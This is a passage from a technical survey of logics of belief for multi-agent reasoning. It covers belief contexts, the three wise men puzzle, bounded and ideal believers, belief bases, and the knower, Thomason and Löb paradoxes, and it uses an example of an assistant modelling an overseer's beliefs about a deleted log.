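Logicians also translate modal logic into first-order logic in another way, by having the quantifiers range over possible worlds. Feng, Wilk and colleagues, in *Translating Multi-Agent Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief into Decidable First-Order Fragments*, trace this kind of theorem proving back decades. They consider the existing translations insufficient for modal systems with certain conditions on the arrows between worlds, such as transitivity, which corresponds to positive introspection. Multilanguage systems use sentences as objects instead of worlds, and they can add positive introspection as another bridge rule.

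Giunchiglia and Serafini also claim that their systems have properties that modal logics lack, and that our intuitions about belief and provability justify these properties. One difference is that in a modal logic with necessitation, everybody believes every axiom and believes that everybody does, whereas an axiom of ε belongs to ε alone. The describer can add d there without making O believe that the log is gone. A modal logician can get the same effect by calling d a premise and exempting it from necessitation, so the advantage of contexts is in keeping track of where each axiom applies. This is more useful when the contexts have to differ in their rules as well as their facts.

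### Introspection from extra bridge rules

The two reflection rules don't make agents aware of their own beliefs. Two more bridge rules do:

- **Positive introspection:** from s: Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝), infer sa: Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝).
- **Negative introspection:** from s: ¬Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝), infer sa: ¬Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝).

Both copy a fact about a's beliefs into a's own context. They presuppose that φ is also a sentence of saa, the context for what a thinks a believes. Axiom 4 then takes four lines:

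1. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝), assumed.
2. O: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝), from 1 by the positive rule.
3. ε: Bel(O, ⌜Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝)⌝), from 2 by reflection up.
4. ε: Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝) → Bel(O, ⌜Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝)⌝), discharging 1.

The same proof, with the negation added at each step, gives axiom 5. Axiom D, which requires consistent beliefs, needs a rule for inferring a contradiction in s from a contradiction in sa. This rule must have the same restriction as reflection up. Without that restriction, supposing d in O's context, where ¬d already holds, would make ε inconsistent. With all these rules at every chain, the system matches KD45, the usual logic of belief.

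The rules can differ from chain to chain. If O has the introspection rules at ε but not at A, O is aware of its own beliefs, but A doesn't credit O with that awareness. In a modal logic, necessitation would make A believe every instance of O's introspection axioms.

### The three wise men

A king tells three wise men that he will put a white or black spot on each man's forehead, and that at least one spot will be white. Each man sees the other two spots but not his own. All three spots are white. The king asks the men in turn whether they know the colour of their own spot. The first says "I do not know", the second says the same, and the third says "White".

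The puzzle is a standard test for logics of belief because the third man has to reason about what the second man thought about the first. Alessandro Cimatti and Luciano Serafini made it their main case study for belief contexts. *Formal specification of beliefs in multi-agent systems* (Benerecetti, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015; first presented at a workshop in 1996) later gave their case study a formal specification, combining a description of the beliefs themselves with a finite presentation in contexts.

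The men are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and w1 means "the first man's spot is white", with w2 and w3 defined likewise. Most of the reasoning takes place in three contexts. Context 3 holds the third man's beliefs, 32 holds what he thinks the second man believes, and 321 holds what he thinks the second man thinks the first man believes.

#### The announcement as common belief

A sentence is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Writing this out would take infinitely many sentences. Instead, one extra context C can hold the common beliefs, and a single bridge rule lets us infer s: φ from C: φ for any non-empty chain s. The rule excludes the empty chain ε because a common belief may be false.

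Initially, C contains two things:

- The announcement, w1 ∨ w2 ∨ w3.
- The facts about sight: if a man's spot is white, the other two believe that it is white, and likewise for black.

Each answer adds to the common beliefs. After the first man speaks, everybody believes ¬Bel(1, ⌜w1⌝), and after the second, everybody believes ¬Bel(2, ⌜w2⌝). These sentences describe what each man believed when the king asked him, so C needs a version for each question. *A Context-Based Mechanization of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Cimatti and Serafini, 2000) allows this by letting different contexts represent one agent's beliefs in different situations. Context 321 draws on the common beliefs at the first question, context 32 on those at the second, and context 3 on those at the third.

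The king's announcement adds to context 321 the fact that at least one spot is white, and the proof needs it there. Before the announcement, every man already knows this fact because he sees two white spots. The third man also knows that the second man knows it, because both of them see the first man's white spot. But the third man can't conclude that the second man knows that the first man knows it. For all the third man knows, his own spot is black. If it were, the second man, who can't see his own spot either, would have to allow that both of their spots are black, and a first man who saw two black spots would not know that any spot was white.

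#### How the third man knows

The third man reasons by contradiction, starting from the supposition that his spot is black:

1. 3: ¬w3, assumed.
2. 3: Bel(2, ⌜¬w3⌝), from 1, because the second man sees the third.
3. 32: ¬w3, from 2 by reflection down.
4. 32: ¬w2, assumed.
5. 32: Bel(1, ⌜¬w2⌝), from 4, because the first man sees the second.
6. 32: Bel(1, ⌜¬w3⌝), from 3, because the first man sees the third.
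7. 321: ¬w2 and ¬w3, from 5 and 6 by reflection down.
8. 321: w1 ∨ w2 ∨ w3, from C, the announcement.
9. 321: w1, from 7 and 8.
10. 32: Bel(1, ⌜w1⌝), from 9 by reflection up.
11. 32: ¬Bel(1, ⌜w1⌝), from C, the first man's answer.
12. 32: w2, because 10 and 11 contradict each other, discharging 4.
13. 3: Bel(2, ⌜w2⌝), from 12 by reflection up.
14. 3: ¬Bel(2, ⌜w2⌝), from C, the second man's answer.
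15. 3: w3, because 13 and 14 contradict each other, discharging 1.
16. ε: Bel(3, ⌜w3⌝), from 15 by reflection up.

Each use of reflection up respects the restriction. At line 10 two assumptions are open, but they belong to contexts 3 and 32, which are both outside 321. By line 13 the assumption made in 32 has already been discharged. If the third man had tried to leave 32 before discharging it, he would have treated the second man's supposition "mine is black" as a belief.

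The third man thinks, "Suppose my spot is black. The second man would see that. He would reason that, if his were black too, the first man would have seen two black spots and known his own was white. The first man did not know, so the second man would have concluded that his own was white. But the second man did not know either, so my spot must be white."

The possible-worlds solution is shorter. There are eight ways to colour three spots. The announcement removes one, the first answer removes another, and the second answer removes two more. The third man's spot is white in all four that remain. This method works well when someone can list the possibilities in advance, but it doesn't show anyone's reasoning.

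#### Deriving "I do not know"

The proof assumes that the third man has heard the first two answers. Predicting those answers is harder. An observer in ε who sees three white spots can use the facts about sight and reflection down to place w2 and w3 in the first man's context, which also contains the announcement. But the observer cannot use the reflection rules to prove that the first man lacks a belief just because it cannot be derived in his context, since the context might be missing something he knows.

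The observer therefore needs a closure rule that infers ¬Bel(a, ⌜φ⌝) when Γ lists everything relevant that a believes and φ does not follow from Γ. For the first man, Γ consists of the announcement, w2 and w3. These are all true whether his spot is white or black, so neither w1 nor ¬w1 follows. He does not know his colour and, if he is honest, says so.

For the second man, Γ contains the announcement, w1, w3 and the first man's failure to know. If the second man's spot were black, the first man would have seen one black and one white spot and still not have known his own colour. Both colours therefore fit what the second man believes, and he also answers "I do not know". The observer can now add both answers to C as consequences of the colours, the rules and the men's honesty, so lines 11 and 14 are no longer separate premises.

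Closure differs from the other rules because new information can undo its conclusions. If someone had whispered "yours is white" to the first man, the list Γ would have been incomplete and the prediction wrong. New information can also undo conclusions drawn from the inertia principle in the log story.

#### Changing the puzzle

Cimatti and Serafini call modularity the basic feature of belief contexts. They also use several variations on the wise men puzzle to argue that belief contexts are elaboration tolerant, meaning that a small change to a problem does not require a major revision of its representation. An agent in a changing situation could then adapt an old representation instead of writing a new one. The claim is easy to test with the proof above, because each variation affects particular entries. In the following examples, all three men know about the change, but none is told the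 colour of his own spot.

| Change | What to edit | Effect on the proof | Third man's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third man is blind | Remove what he sees from C | None | White |
| The second man is blind | Remove what he sees from C | Line 2 fails | I do not know |
| The second man does not hear the first answer | Keep that answer out of 32 | Line 11 fails | I do not know |
| The third man's spot is black | Replace w3 by ¬w3 in ε | The second man answers "White", so line 14 is false | Black |

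The blind third man gets the right answer because the proof relies only on what the other two see and say. In the last case, he needs the closure rule. If his spot had been white, the second man's information would not have settled the second man's own colour. But the second man did know his colour, so the third man's spot must be black.

These edits are all local, and none of them changes the reflection rules. Someone who wrote the same sentences in modal logic, with belief operators, could make the same edits and, by the embedding theorem, get the same results. Contexts have a clearer advantage over a hand-drawn set of possible worlds, where blinding one man changes which worlds he can tell apart and so changes many arrows at once.

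#### Running the proofs on a computer

Cimatti and Serafini (1995), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Belief Contexts III*, produced mechanised solutions to the wise men and other standard case studies. They report that the proofs need only a few conceptual steps, which resemble the usual patterns of reasoning about beliefs, and that this makes proof search easier to understand and automate. Search strategies that exploit the structure of the problem are also easier to write. Large parts of the reasoning stay within one context, where a general-purpose decision procedure can handle them efficiently.

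The wise men proof shows how this division of labour could work. Line 9 and the contradictions at lines 12 and 15 are plain propositional logic, which truth tables can settle. The program needs knowledge of beliefs only to decide which context to enter, what to bring into it and when to leave. Truth tables can also handle most of what the closure rule requires here, since they show that neither w1 nor ¬w1 follows from the first man's information.

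The hard part is choosing the chain. Someone who knows the puzzle can tell the program to enter 3, then 32, then 321, but with three agents there are already 27 chains of length three, or 12 if no agent appears twice in a row. The case studies show that belief contexts can organise a proof once the relevant viewpoints are clear, but give less indication of how a program should find those viewpoints in an unfamiliar situation.

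## Agents with limited reasoning or a different vocabulary

The third wise man answered "White" because he trusted the second man's reasoning. If the second man had missed what the first answer implied, his "I do not know" would have given no information, and the third man could have said "White" with a black spot on his forehead. The proof ruled out this mistake because every context in it had full classical logic. Contexts can also have weaker logics and different vocabularies.

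### Local models and compatibility

Ghidini and Giunchiglia's semantics gives each context its own local models and restricts which sets of them can occur together. Its exact definitions are:

- A local model of a propositional language gives each basic sentence a truth value.
- A compatibility sequence picks one set of local models for each context.
- A compatibility relation is a set of compatibility sequences.
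- A model is a compatibility relation that has at least one sequence and does not include the sequence made up entirely of empty sets.

Within one sequence, a sentence φ holds in a context if φ is true in every local model that the sequence assigns to that context. The whole model satisfies i: φ if φ holds in context i in every sequence.

The log story gives an example with two contexts, ε and O. Let O's language have one basic sentence, d ("the log is gone"), so O has two possible local models. Let ε have two basic sentences, Bel(O, ⌜d⌝) and Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝), and let each sequence pick a single local model for ε. Four local models for ε and four sets of local models for O make sixteen combinations. Now require that ε makes Bel(O, ⌜φ⌝) true exactly when φ holds in O. Four combinations survive:

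| O's local models | Bel(O, ⌜d⌝) | Bel(O, ⌜¬d⌝) | O's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| d true | true | false | thinks the log is gone |
| d false | false | true | thinks the log is intact |
| one of each | false | false | undecided |
| none | true | true | inconsistent |

In the last row both sentences hold in O because there is no local model to make either of them false. Anyone who takes O to be consistent can delete that row.

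This semantics separates two kinds of ignorance. If O is undecided about the log, O has two local models in one row. If the person describing O does not know what O thinks, the model contains several rows. A model with the first and third rows satisfies neither ε: Bel(O, ⌜d⌝) nor ε: ¬Bel(O, ⌜d⌝).

Ghidini and Giunchiglia illustrate O's kind of ignorance with their box of two balls. Suppose a wall hides everything from Mr. Pink except the left position, where he sees no ball. His context then has three local models, with a ball in the centre only, on the right only, or in both places. "There is a ball in the centre" is true in some of these and false in others, so his context doesn't settle whether it is true. For Mr. Blue, who sees only a left and a right position, the same sentence has no meaning.

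The views need not add up to a complete picture of the world. Two balls fit into six sectors in fifteen ways, but Blue and Pink have only twelve compatible pairs of views, even without the wall. When both men see two balls, the balls lie on one diagonal or the other, and both arrangements produce the same two views. If diagonals are not allowed, nine arrangements remain and each has its own pair of views. Ghidini and Giunchiglia consider it an advantage not to need a complete picture when combining databases that different people built independently, since nobody may be able to reconstruct the complete database behind them. Similarly, an assistant can relate its overseer's view to its own without first working out the full state of the server.

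### Ideal and real believers

*Ideal and real belief about belief* (Giunchiglia, 2001) distinguishes ideal beliefs, which have idealised properties, from real beliefs, which may lack them. An earlier version of the paper says that real agents are unlikely to possess these properties. In a 1996 companion paper, Giunchiglia and colleagues give rules that generate an ideal believer, then modify them to generate real believers. These are the inference rules of a context system, so each way of falling short of the ideal corresponds to a change in a context or bridge rule.

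An ideal O who believes p and p → q also believes q, by reflection down, modus ponens and reflection up. Each step can fail separately.

- **Weaker inference.** O's context may lack modus ponens, or allow only so many uses of it. With a limit of two uses, an O who believes p₀, p₀ → p₁, p₁ → p₂ and p₂ → p₃ gets as far as p₂.
- **Weaker reflection up.** O's context contains q, but ε does not credit O with believing it. O's context then represents what O could work out, and Bel represents what O has actually concluded.
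- **Weaker reflection down.** ε credits O with p, but O's context has no p to reason from. O might have accepted p in one conversation and not have it in mind in the next.

Together, the bridge rules reflection down and reflection up reduce the sixteen combinations to the four in the table. Reflection down alone leaves nine. In one of the five additional combinations, d is true in O's only local model, but ε contains no belief of O's about the log.

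Weaker inference is harder to express with local models than in the proof system, where one can delete a rule. If p and p → q are true in every local model of O's context, then q is too, because each local model obeys classical logic. O's context can therefore omit a consequence only if its local models are non-classical. Ghidini's *Modelling (Un)Bounded Beliefs* (1999) extends local models semantics to cover both omniscient agents and agents whose limited resources prevent omniscience.

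According to Giunchiglia, being ideal is a much weaker and more granular property than logical omniscience. The usual modal logics make every agent omniscient at every depth of nesting. In a context system, O can be a perfect reasoner while A represents O as an imperfect one, or the reverse.

### Expecting too much of O

*Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two computer agents about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules. The second says yes, so the first concludes that it must also know whether White can force a win. The second agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play. The rules determine the answer, but no foreseeable computer could search all the possible games to find it.

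Assistants can make the same mistake over much shorter inferences. Suppose that O reads a storage report which says that the disk with the log on it has 40 gigabytes more free space than yesterday. Call this v. O also knows that only the deletion of the log could free so much space, so O believes v → d. A knows that O has both pieces of information and reasons:

1. AO: v, because O read the report.
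2. AO: v → d, because O knows how large the log is.
3. AO: d, by modus ponens.
4. A: Bel(O, ⌜d⌝), by reflection up.

A had earlier concluded by inertia that O still thought the log was intact. A now withdraws this conclusion because O seems to have learned otherwise, and sees no need to warn O. But O skimmed the report and never connected the two facts. O has not noticed that v, v → d and ¬d in its context contradict each other, and promises the log to the auditor.

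A was right about both premises, and its only error was in step 3, which draws an inference in AO that O did not make. Removing modus ponens from AO entirely would make A miss inferences that O does make. For example, A expects O to promise the log because O believes that the log is intact and that intact logs are available to auditors, and this prediction also needs modus ponens. A has to estimate which inferences O will make, and no choice of bridge rules can provide that estimate.

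### Quoting and translating

A may also misjudge O by describing O's beliefs in terms that O doesn't know. If O believes that the log is intact but has never read the index that lists it as "file 7", then "O believes that file 7 is intact" is false on an opaque reading and true on a transparent one. Philosophers traditionally explain the two readings by distinguishing a belief de dicto, which is held in a particular wording, from a belief de re, which is about a particular thing however it is described.

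In *Formalizing Belief Reports*, Bouquet and Ghidini (1998) argue instead that a reporter can either quote another agent's belief, which keeps the report opaque, or translate it into the reporter's own language, which allows a transparent reading. A context system can do both at once because each context has its own language.

In the log story, A's quoted report is Bel(O, ⌜Intact(log)⌝). The corner marks name a sentence of O's language. A knows that log = file7, but this is a fact about a file, so A can't use it to change the sentence. For the translated report, A needs a relation between O and the file itself, such as ThinksIntact(O, log). Here "log" belongs to A's language and stands for a file, so A can replace it with "file7" and conclude ThinksIntact(O, file7). Jane makes a translated report in this sense when she points at Clark Kent and says that Lois believes he is strong.

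A can use the quoted report to predict that O will promise "the log" to the auditor but will not recognise a request for "file 7". A can use the translated report to work out which file to restore so that O can keep the promise. A must not add the translated report to O's context by reflection down, because AO would then contain "file 7 is intact" and A would expect O to answer questions about a file name that O has never seen.

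Translation also depends on the reporter being right. If A has misread the index and the log is really file 9, the quoted report is still true but the translated one is false. Some words have no translation, such as Pink's "centre" in Blue's language. Even a word that both languages share can differ in meaning, since a ball on Pink's left may be on Blue's right.

### Belief bases

Lorini's lists of explicit beliefs, called belief bases, offer a route to limited nested belief that needs no bridge rules. A state in his logic consists of one list for each agent, together with the basic sentences that are true. The lists may contain sentences about other agents' lists. He then defines two kinds of belief:

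- Agent a explicitly believes α, written E_a α, if α is on a's list.
- Agent a implicitly believes φ, written I_a φ, if φ is true in every state that a considers possible. These are the states that make all the sentences on a's list true and respect the common ground, which is what the agents commonly believe.

Lorini calls the set of states that respect the common ground a "context", but this context represents shared information rather than one agent's point of view.

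His own example fits a version of the log story in which O has learned of the deletion. O's list contains only d, and A's list contains d and E_O d. It is common ground that if the log is gone, the auditor must be told (d → t). A and O both believe t implicitly but not explicitly, and A implicitly believes that O implicitly believes t.

Combining the two operators lets A avoid its mistake about the storage report. t is on O's list in some of the states A considers possible but not in others, so A implicitly believes neither E_O t nor ¬E_O t. A can recognise that t follows from what O believes and still leave open whether O has drawn that conclusion.

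The logic has no kind of belief between explicit and implicit. An agent with d and t on its list need not explicitly believe "d and t", but it implicitly believes every logical consequence of the sentences on its list, however remote. The logic also doesn't guarantee introspection, because the states that A considers possible must make the sentences on A's list true but need not give A the same list.

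Deciding whether some state satisfies a given formula of Lorini's logic is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known method always solves such problems in polynomial time. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, also studied model checking, which is deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. This takes polynomial time for an ordinary Kripke model, which lists its worlds one by one, but it is PSPACE-hard with belief bases, because a few short lists can stand for a huge number of states. Belief bases do make it simpler to construct a model with every possible hierarchy of beliefs. Earlier constructions had to build up first-order beliefs, then second-order beliefs and so on, whereas Lorini takes the set of all possible combinations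 of lists.

### Belief at a given level of effort

Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026) represents intermediate levels of reasoning with a separate belief operator for each. B₀φ means that the agent believes φ with almost no effort, B₁φ means that it believes φ after one round of inference, and so on.

The worlds in this logic have three truth values: true, false and "both", meaning that the sentence and its negation both have support. A world supports v → d if v is false or "both", or if d is true or "both". An agent believes φ at level 0 if every world in its set supports φ. The agent discards some worlds to move up a level. A world rules out a basic sentence by making it false, and rules out its negation by making it true. The agent discards a world w if some basic sentence p has the value "both" in every world in the set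 that rules out at least as much as w. The agent believes φ at level k if every world left after k rounds supports φ.

In the storage report example, O starts with v and v → d. A world where v is "both" and d is false supports each of these but not d, so O does not believe d at level 0. Any world in O's set that makes d false must give v the value "both" to support O's two starting beliefs. The first round eliminates all of these worlds, so O believes d at level 1. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that k rounds of elimination match k rounds of resolution, the rule that infers "x or y" from "p or x" and "not-p or y". The agent believes every classical consequence of its knowledge base at some level.

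Agents in this logic know what they believe and do not believe at their current level. At level 0, for example, O believes that it does not believe d at level 0. But it believes neither B₁d (that it believes d at level 1) nor ¬B₁d, because finding out would take effort that level 0 excludes. It does not even believe "B₁d or not B₁d". In an earlier version, from 2013, an agent could tell at level 0 whether it would believe something at level 8. The chess players would have needed that ability, but Lakemeyer and Levesque now consider it much too strong.

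Deciding whether an agent with a given knowledge base believes a sentence at level k takes time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base, even if the sentence contains nested beliefs. This holds when k, the length of that sentence and the length of each stored sentence are held constant. The value of k matters in practice because each round may combine every pair of stored clauses and the bound grows steeply with k.

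The result no longer holds if we assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent (axiom D), even though this looks like the most modest of the usual conditions on belief. An agent that knows only φ then believes at level 0 that it will not believe ¬ψ at level 1 exactly when φ entails ψ. Deciding what the agent believes at level 0 would therefore include testing for full logical consequence, which is co-NP-complete and so has no known polynomial-time solution.

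Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic covers one agent's beliefs about itself, and the knowledge base cannot mention beliefs. An assistant could borrow the idea by giving AO its own level. At level 0, AO would not contain d, and A would not assume that O had understood the storage report. The polynomial bound would need a new proof for several agents, and A would still have to infer from O's behaviour how far O usually reasons.

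## How a belief predicate produces paradox

In the belief contexts described so far, each language can name only the sentences of contexts nested inside it, not its own. This restriction is artificial for an assistant that stores its beliefs as text, because the assistant can quote and edit its own sentences as easily as O's. Perlis (1988) argues in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that such editing is an elementary part of using a language. A listener may remark that "John is here" would have been clearer than "Mr. Smith is here", and an agent must be able to represent that substitution to understand the remark. But once a language can name and edit its own sentences, a few plausible principles about knowledge or belief contradict each other.

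### Building the diagonal sentence

Suppose that a language has a predicate Know, where Know(⌜φ⌝) means that a certain agent knows φ. The language also has a name for each of its formulas and a function, fill, that does one piece of editing. If x names a formula with a blank in it, fill(x) names the sentence that results from writing the formula's own name in the blank. Four steps then lead to a sentence that is equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence":

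1. Let F(y) be the formula ¬Know(fill(y)), where y is the blank.
2. Let D be F with its own name in the blank, so D is ¬Know(fill(⌜F(y)⌝)).
3. fill(⌜F(y)⌝) = ⌜D⌝, because filling F with its own name produces D.
4. Replacing equals by equals in D gives D ↔ ¬Know(⌜D⌝).

D is a diagonal sentence. It doesn't contain the word "this" or anything like it, so banning such words would not remove it. The general result is the fixed-point lemma. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) uses it in this form: for any formula φ(x), there is a sentence θ for which the theory proves θ ↔ φ(⌜θ⌝). The language doesn't need a special function for editing text, because Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can represent the same edits once every formula has a code number. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, is strong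 enough for the lemma to hold.

### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Richard Montague proved that a theory with diagonal sentences cannot contain both of these principles:

- **Truth:** Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ.
- **Necessitation:** if the theory proves φ, it also proves Know(⌜φ⌝).

The proof takes five lines:

1. D ↔ ¬Know(⌜D⌝), the diagonal sentence.
2. Know(⌜D⌝) → D, by truth.
3. ¬Know(⌜D⌝), because by 1 and 2 the agent could know D only if it did not know D.
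4. D, from 1 and 3.
5. Know(⌜D⌝), from 4 by necessitation, which contradicts 3.

The proof doesn't assume that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows, or that it is aware of its own knowledge. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not give φ → Know(⌜φ⌝), which would make the agent know every truth. It applies to line 4 because the proof of D rests on no temporary assumptions.

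Alfred Tarski had already shown that a language with diagonal sentences cannot have a predicate True for which True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ always holds. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes Montague's result as a generalisation of Tarski's theorem. Montague's truth principle is one half of Tarski's equivalence with "know" in place of "true", and necessitation is the other half restricted to theorems. Tarski's theorem also affects the sentence "O has some false belief", ∃x(Bel(O, x) ∧ ¬True(x)). If x can stand for sentences that contain True, the truth predicate needs some restriction, whatever we assume about belief.

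### The knower paradox

Montague and David Kaplan had published a similar paradox in 1960, in a paper called "A Paradox Regained". It began with the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces an examination on a day that the pupils cannot know in advance, and the pupils seem able to prove that no such day exists. Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988) describe the paper as reconstructing this puzzle as a variant of the liar paradox. Kaplan and Montague used three principles:

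- **Truth:** Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ.
- **Knowledge of truth:** Know(⌜Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝).
- **Closure:** if arithmetic proves φ → ψ and the agent knows φ, the agent knows ψ.

Their diagonal sentence, E, is equivalent to "the agent knows that E is false", or E ↔ Know(⌜¬E⌝). The contradiction again takes five lines:

1. Know(⌜¬E⌝) → ¬E, by truth.
2. ¬E, because if E held, the agent would know ¬E, and by 1 ¬E would hold.
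3. Know(⌜Know(⌜¬E⌝) → ¬E⌝), by knowledge of truth.
4. Know(⌜¬E⌝), from 3 by closure, because arithmetic proves that line 1 implies line 2.
5. E, from 4, which contradicts 2.

Montague's later version is simpler because, as Gorbow notes, necessitation turns the truth principle into knowledge of truth in one step. Jerzak (2017) writes in *Non-Classical Knowledge* that the orthodox view is that one of the three principles must be rejected, but he blames classical logic instead.

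Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* replaces the second principle with a seemingly much weaker assumption, that the agent knows some simple tautology, and still derives a contradiction. But Grim's closure principle covers whatever follows in the entire theory, which includes the truth principle, whereas Kaplan and Montague's covers only what arithmetic proves. If closure is limited to arithmetic, Grim's weaker assumption produces no contradiction, because all three principles hold when we read "the agent knows φ" as "φ is a theorem of arithmetic". The paradox therefore depends on the agent being able to use the truth principle in its own reasoning.

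### Thomason's result for belief

Beliefs can be false, so dropping the truth principle might seem to solve the problem for belief. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it does not. From here on, Bφ is short for Bel(⌜φ⌝), so B is still a predicate that applies to names. As Perlis lists them, Thomason's conditions are:

1. Bφ → BBφ. The agent believes that it has the beliefs it has.
2. B(Bφ → φ). For each φ, the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true.
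3. Bφ, for every logically valid φ.
4. B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). The agent's beliefs are closed under implication.

If the agent also believes a suitable theory of arithmetic, it believes every sentence. In other words, an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe that Robinson arithmetic is true (Cross 2001, *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief*).

One way to prove this is to repeat Montague's argument inside the agent's beliefs, with D now equivalent to ¬BD:

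1. B(D ↔ ¬BD), because the agent believes arithmetic.
2. B(BD → D), by condition 2.
3. B¬BD, from 1 and 2.
4. BD, from 1 and 3.
5. BBD, from 4 by condition 1.
6. B(contradiction), from 3 and 5, so the agent believes everything.

These lines require only that the agent trust its own beliefs, not that those beliefs be true. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, every agent has this trust, in the sense that it believes Bφ → φ for every φ. If the agent believes φ, it also believes Bφ → φ, because φ implies it. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ, which also implies Bφ → φ.

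The theory that describes the agent stays consistent unless it also has an axiom that the agent is consistent. Even without that axiom, the description is useless. If A's model of O met Thomason's conditions, AO would contain every sentence, so A could not predict what O will tell the auditor.

Perlis attributes the problem to agents that form beliefs about their whole set of beliefs. He gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs. If the agent comes to believe that it has only two, it then has three, and the new belief is false. Condition 2 similarly has the agent judge a set of beliefs that includes the judgment itself.

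The proof also relies on the agent drawing conclusions at lines 3, 4 and 6. A less capable reasoner might stop before reaching the contradiction, but would reach it with more time. Cross argued that a result like Thomason's holds even without assuming that belief is closed under deduction or otherwise ideal. In the journal's abstract, he writes that he shows this, but in a corrected abstract he writes only that he asserts it. He also warns there of technical mistakes in the formulations of Lemmas 1–4 and Theorem 2, which he corrects on his website. The theorem as first printed is therefore unreliable.

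There is still reason to expect some result of this kind, because anyone who describes O can define a new predicate, "follows from what O believes", which is closed under deduction however poorly O reasons. Paradox may then return for this predicate. Whether it does depends on exactly which other conditions the predicate meets, so errors in stating them matter.

### Löb's theorem for belief

An agent might avoid Thomason's result by being less sure of itself. It could accept Bφ → φ only for subjects on which it has reason to trust its judgment, instead of for every φ. A theorem that Martin Löb proved about provability in 1955 shows how little room this leaves. Its version for belief is

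B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ.

An agent that believes "if I believe φ, then φ" must already believe φ. This theorem holds for any agent that satisfies axiom K (closure under implication), axiom 4 (positive introspection) and necessitation, as long as the language has diagonal sentences. The proof below shortens the one in Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). It uses a diagonal sentence L equivalent to "if the agent believes L, then φ".

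1. B(Bφ → φ), assumed.
2. B(L ↔ (BL → φ)), by necessitation.
3. B(BL → (BBL → Bφ)), because L implies BL → φ; axiom K, applied twice, turns this into a theorem about belief, and necessitation makes the agent believe it.
4. B(BL → BBL), because the agent believes axiom 4 by necessitation.
5. B(BL → Bφ), from 3 and 4.
6. B(BL → φ), from 1 and 5.
7. BL, from 2 and 6.
8. BBL, from 7 by axiom 4.
9. Bφ, from 6 and 8.

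Suppose A has no opinion on whether the backup is complete. By Löb's theorem, A cannot even believe "if I believe the backup is complete, then it is". The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents modest, because they trust only the beliefs they have good reasons for.

Modesty conflicts with the axiom that the agent is consistent. Let ⊥ be a contradiction. The consistency axiom, ¬B⊥, is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes this by necessitation, so B(B⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's theorem then gives B⊥. The theory therefore proves both B⊥ and ¬B⊥. The proof does not use negative introspection. Ahrenbach calls this result the "Consistency Disaster" and compares it to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

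The contradiction arises because necessitation makes the agent believe that it is consistent; the agent's consistency alone does not cause it. A theory can safely include ¬B⊥ as a premise exempt from necessitation. For example, provability in ordinary arithmetic satisfies axioms K and 4 and necessitation, and arithmetic is consistent even though it cannot prove that it is.

### Why ordinary KD45 is consistent

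KD45 is itself consistent, since the two-world model of the log story satisfies all its axioms. Perlis points out that the stronger logic S5 is also consistent. The language of KD45 has no names for sentences and so no diagonal sentences, and the contradiction appears only if someone adds them.

The log story shows what such an addition does. The log is gone and O does not believe it, so the equivalence d ↔ ¬B_O d happens to be true. KD45 allows this, but it does not allow O to believe the equivalence:

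- If O believed d, O would infer ¬B_O d and so believe d ∧ ¬B_O d, which is unbelievable in KD45.
- If O did not believe d, then by negative introspection O would believe ¬B_O d, and would infer d after all.

O need not believe an equivalence about a log file, but the equivalence for a diagonal sentence is a theorem, so by necessitation O must believe it.

Facts about the world can cause the same trouble without any quotation. Someone could wire an alarm to a perfect detector of O's beliefs so that it rings at noon if and only if O does not believe it will. KD45 can describe this device but has no model in which O learns how the device works.

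Montague concluded that necessity should be an operator, because if it were a predicate of sentences, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". Perlis and Grim reply that operators are safe only because their languages are less expressive. Grim tests this with a version of Robinson arithmetic that has variables for whole sentences and an operator on sentences. Some sentences in his system also serve as codes for others, much as numbers do in Gödel's method, and this produces diagonal sentences for the operator. The system is consistent if Robinson arithmetic is, but it becomes inconsistent if the operator obeys the knower principles for coded sentences. An operator that obeys the same principles for the sentences themselves can be added without inconsistency.

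Halbach discusses sentence variables as a way for operators to express "O has some false belief". Grim's result favors this approach, because the paradox requires the coding as well as the variables.

### Ahrenbach's logics for reflective agents

Ahrenbach objects to excluding diagonal sentences from an agent's language. Humans can reason about self-referential sentences, and he expects any advanced artificial agent to do the same. He therefore considers four logics unsuitable for such agents: KD45, S5, Hintikka's logic of knowledge, and Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief.

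He also argues that many of these logics already contain self-reference, because researchers often add common knowledge to them. A sentence is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge, so the definition refers to itself. But this kind of self-reference is harmless, and the standard logics of common knowledge have models. Unlike the sentence's own name in D and L, the defined term never occurs under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional.

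Ahrenbach's solution is to remove positive introspection, without which the proof of Löb's theorem fails. He also removes negative introspection for belief, because in his system it would bring positive introspection back. He keeps these principles:

- Knowledge and belief are each closed under implication.
- Whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent believes it.
- The agent's beliefs are consistent.
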